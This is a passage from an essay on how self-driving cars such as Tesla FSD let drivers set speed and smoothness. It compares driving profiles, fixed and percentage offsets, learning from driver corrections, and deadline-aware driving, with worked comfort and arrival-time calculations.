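The best-documented complaint is *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), in which Fred Lambert, the editor of the news site Electrek, describes how a car in Standard mode reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Quebec less than two minutes after he switched the system on. He found Chill mode too slow and Hurry mode too fast. With the old control, he would have set an offset of 15 km/h, and the car would have stayed at about 65 km/h. Standard did suit him on the motorway, where it cruised at 111 km/h.

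This is one drive, and the recording doesn't show which profile was active, but it illustrates how the same profile can suit a driver on one road and not on another. Driving two kilometres at 78 km/h instead of 65 saves 18 seconds.

Lambert prefers a fixed offset, but an offset of 15 km/h means driving 15% over the limit in a 100 km/h zone and 50% over it in a 30 km/h zone, where pedestrians are most at risk. A percentage offset avoids this problem, but in October 2025 an owner complained to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), that the car often ignored the percentage and drove much faster or slower. The owner had wanted to limit the car to 10 over the speed limit.

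Tesla's AI lead, Ashok Elluswamy, defended the change in August 2026, writing that "Max speed control is an anti pattern" and that the company was working to better learn users' implied preferences, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy*. In software, an anti-pattern is a common solution that does more harm than good. Elluswamy's post didn't explain the harm, but a plausible explanation is that any fixed speed suits only some roads, so the driver has to keep adjusting it.

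Drivers still make adjustments even with the profiles. The Teslarati writer, who uses the system for more than 72% of their driving, changes profile constantly. An owner in Australia told Elluswamy that incorrect speed zones were their main reason for taking over. Another owner replied that Tesla should accept liability for speeding tickets if it wouldn't let drivers set the speed.

The Australian complaint suggests that setting a maximum speed can also protect drivers when the car gets the speed limit wrong. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one, a profile or an offset starts from the wrong limit, but an absolute maximum of 30 km/h still holds. Learning the driver's preferences wouldn't help, because the error is in the speed limit.

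Some complaints are about too few steps rather than too few controls. After one update to version 14, Teslarati found a large gap between neighbouring profiles. Its writer Klender reports that changing from Mad Max to Hurry slowed the car abruptly enough to shift the body forward. More profiles would narrow the gaps, and a gradual transition would remove the jolt. If the new speed is 15 km/h lower, slowing at 2 m/s² takes about 2 seconds, while slowing at 0.3 m/s² takes about 14 seconds and most passengers would hardly notice. Neither more profiles nor a gradual transition would let a driver combine a high speed with few lane changes.

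### Learning from corrections

Tesla's FSD version 15 shows one way a car might learn from its driver. It reached early-access users in November 2026, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. The car can slow down for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car no longer slows down there, according to Reed (2026) in *Tesla FSD 15.0.3 Release Notes*. The driver can delete the saved location in a menu.

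Two corrections are weak evidence of a lasting preference. The driver may have been late on both mornings, or the car may have slowed down too much because it misread the speed limit. A car that learns what the driver did but not why will repeat the correction on days when the reason no longer applies. The car could ask after the second correction whether to remember it, and the driver could answer with one tap.

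Learned preferences are also harder for a driver to check than an explicit setting. A driver who sets 65 km/h can see at once whether the car holds that speed. If the control system has learned a preference for hurrying, the driver may not find out until the car speeds.

### The case for a single control

Simple controls are an advantage, especially for a passenger who takes a robotaxi once a month. Shah and colleagues describe an earlier study by their group in which participants could adjust several settings but often chose a preset style. The researchers recommend offering presets together with finer personal adjustment.

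A single control is also easier to test, because five profiles require tests of only five driving styles. Five separate controls with five levels each produce 3,125 combinations, and some of these could make the car drive in ways that no developer has seen. Two such controls produce 25 combinations, which is still manageable.

A designer can also improve the single control by making it change driving behaviors one after another instead of all together. As the setting rises, the car could first increase its cruising speed to the legal limit, then accelerate and brake harder, and then take corners faster. The time gap and the duration of lane changes could stay at comfortable values, since changing them saves almost no time. On the city trip, the late, queasy passenger would then save the 38 seconds at a low setting, without harder braking.

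This path would suit most people whose main concern is the car's acceleration. It would be wrong for the nervous passenger, who might accept brisk acceleration long before a higher speed. Any single path has to fix the order in which passengers give things up, but that order varies from passenger to passenger.

### Speed, smoothness and arrival time

The smallest improvement is to give speed and smoothness separate controls. One would set cruising speed within the legal limit, and the other would set acceleration, braking, jerk and cornering together. A passenger who is late and gets carsick could then choose a high speed and a smooth ride, while a late passenger who doesn't get carsick could choose a brisker ride at the same speed. A nervous passenger would need a third control, for following distance and overtaking, or a car that keeps a long gap by default.

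Settings that depend on the situation could make the car brake softly near pedestrians without making it slow to pull away elsewhere, and the passenger wouldn't have to adjust anything. But they also make the car less predictable. If it drives gently on one street and briskly on the next, passengers may not know whether it has responded to a crossing or made a mistake. A smoothness control could be added to shift all of these settings in the same direction.

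Neither design accounts for how much the passenger's time is worth on a given day. A deadline-aware policy would ask for the desired arrival time and calculate that value from it. In the scheduling-cost example, a saved minute was worth six times as much to a passenger who was already late as to one with plenty of slack. The best acceleration in the pulling-away model rises with the square root of the value of time, so if 1 m/s² is best for a passenger with slack, about 2.4 m/s² is best when the same passenger is late. For a queasy passenger whose comfort weight is four times as high, the two values are 0.5 and 1.2 m/s². A steady speed has no comfort penalty in this model, so the car would cruise at the limit in all four cases.

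The car could also change its driving style during the trip. Suppose a brisk style would save 30 seconds over the second half. If trip times have the standard deviation of 102 seconds assumed earlier, and the two halves contribute equally and independently to that variation, the second half has a standard deviation of 72 seconds.

| Expected arrival at the halfway point, if the car stays gentle | Chance of being on time, gentle | Chance of being on time, brisk |
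|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes early | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Exactly on time | 50% | 66% |
| 4 minutes late | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

In the first case, driving briskly would make the passenger less comfortable for almost no benefit. In the second, it would give them a much better chance of arriving on time. In the last, they will be late either way, and the choice depends on whether arriving three and a half minutes late is better than arriving four minutes late. It may be better for a meeting, but it makes no difference to a passenger who has missed a train. The car would need the type of deadline as an input.

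A deadline should change only the value placed on time, not the weights on collisions and traffic rules. Otherwise the car would take the biggest risks with passengers who left the least time for their trip. Passengers could also learn to enter a false deadline to get a faster ride, although they would have to put up with harder braking.

Shared rides remain difficult with any of these controls because everyone in the car gets the same braking. Suppose two passengers value time equally, but the best acceleration is 2 m/s² for one and 1 m/s² for the other. If the car minimises the sum of their costs, it accelerates at about 1.3 m/s², which is closer to what the more sensitive passenger wants.
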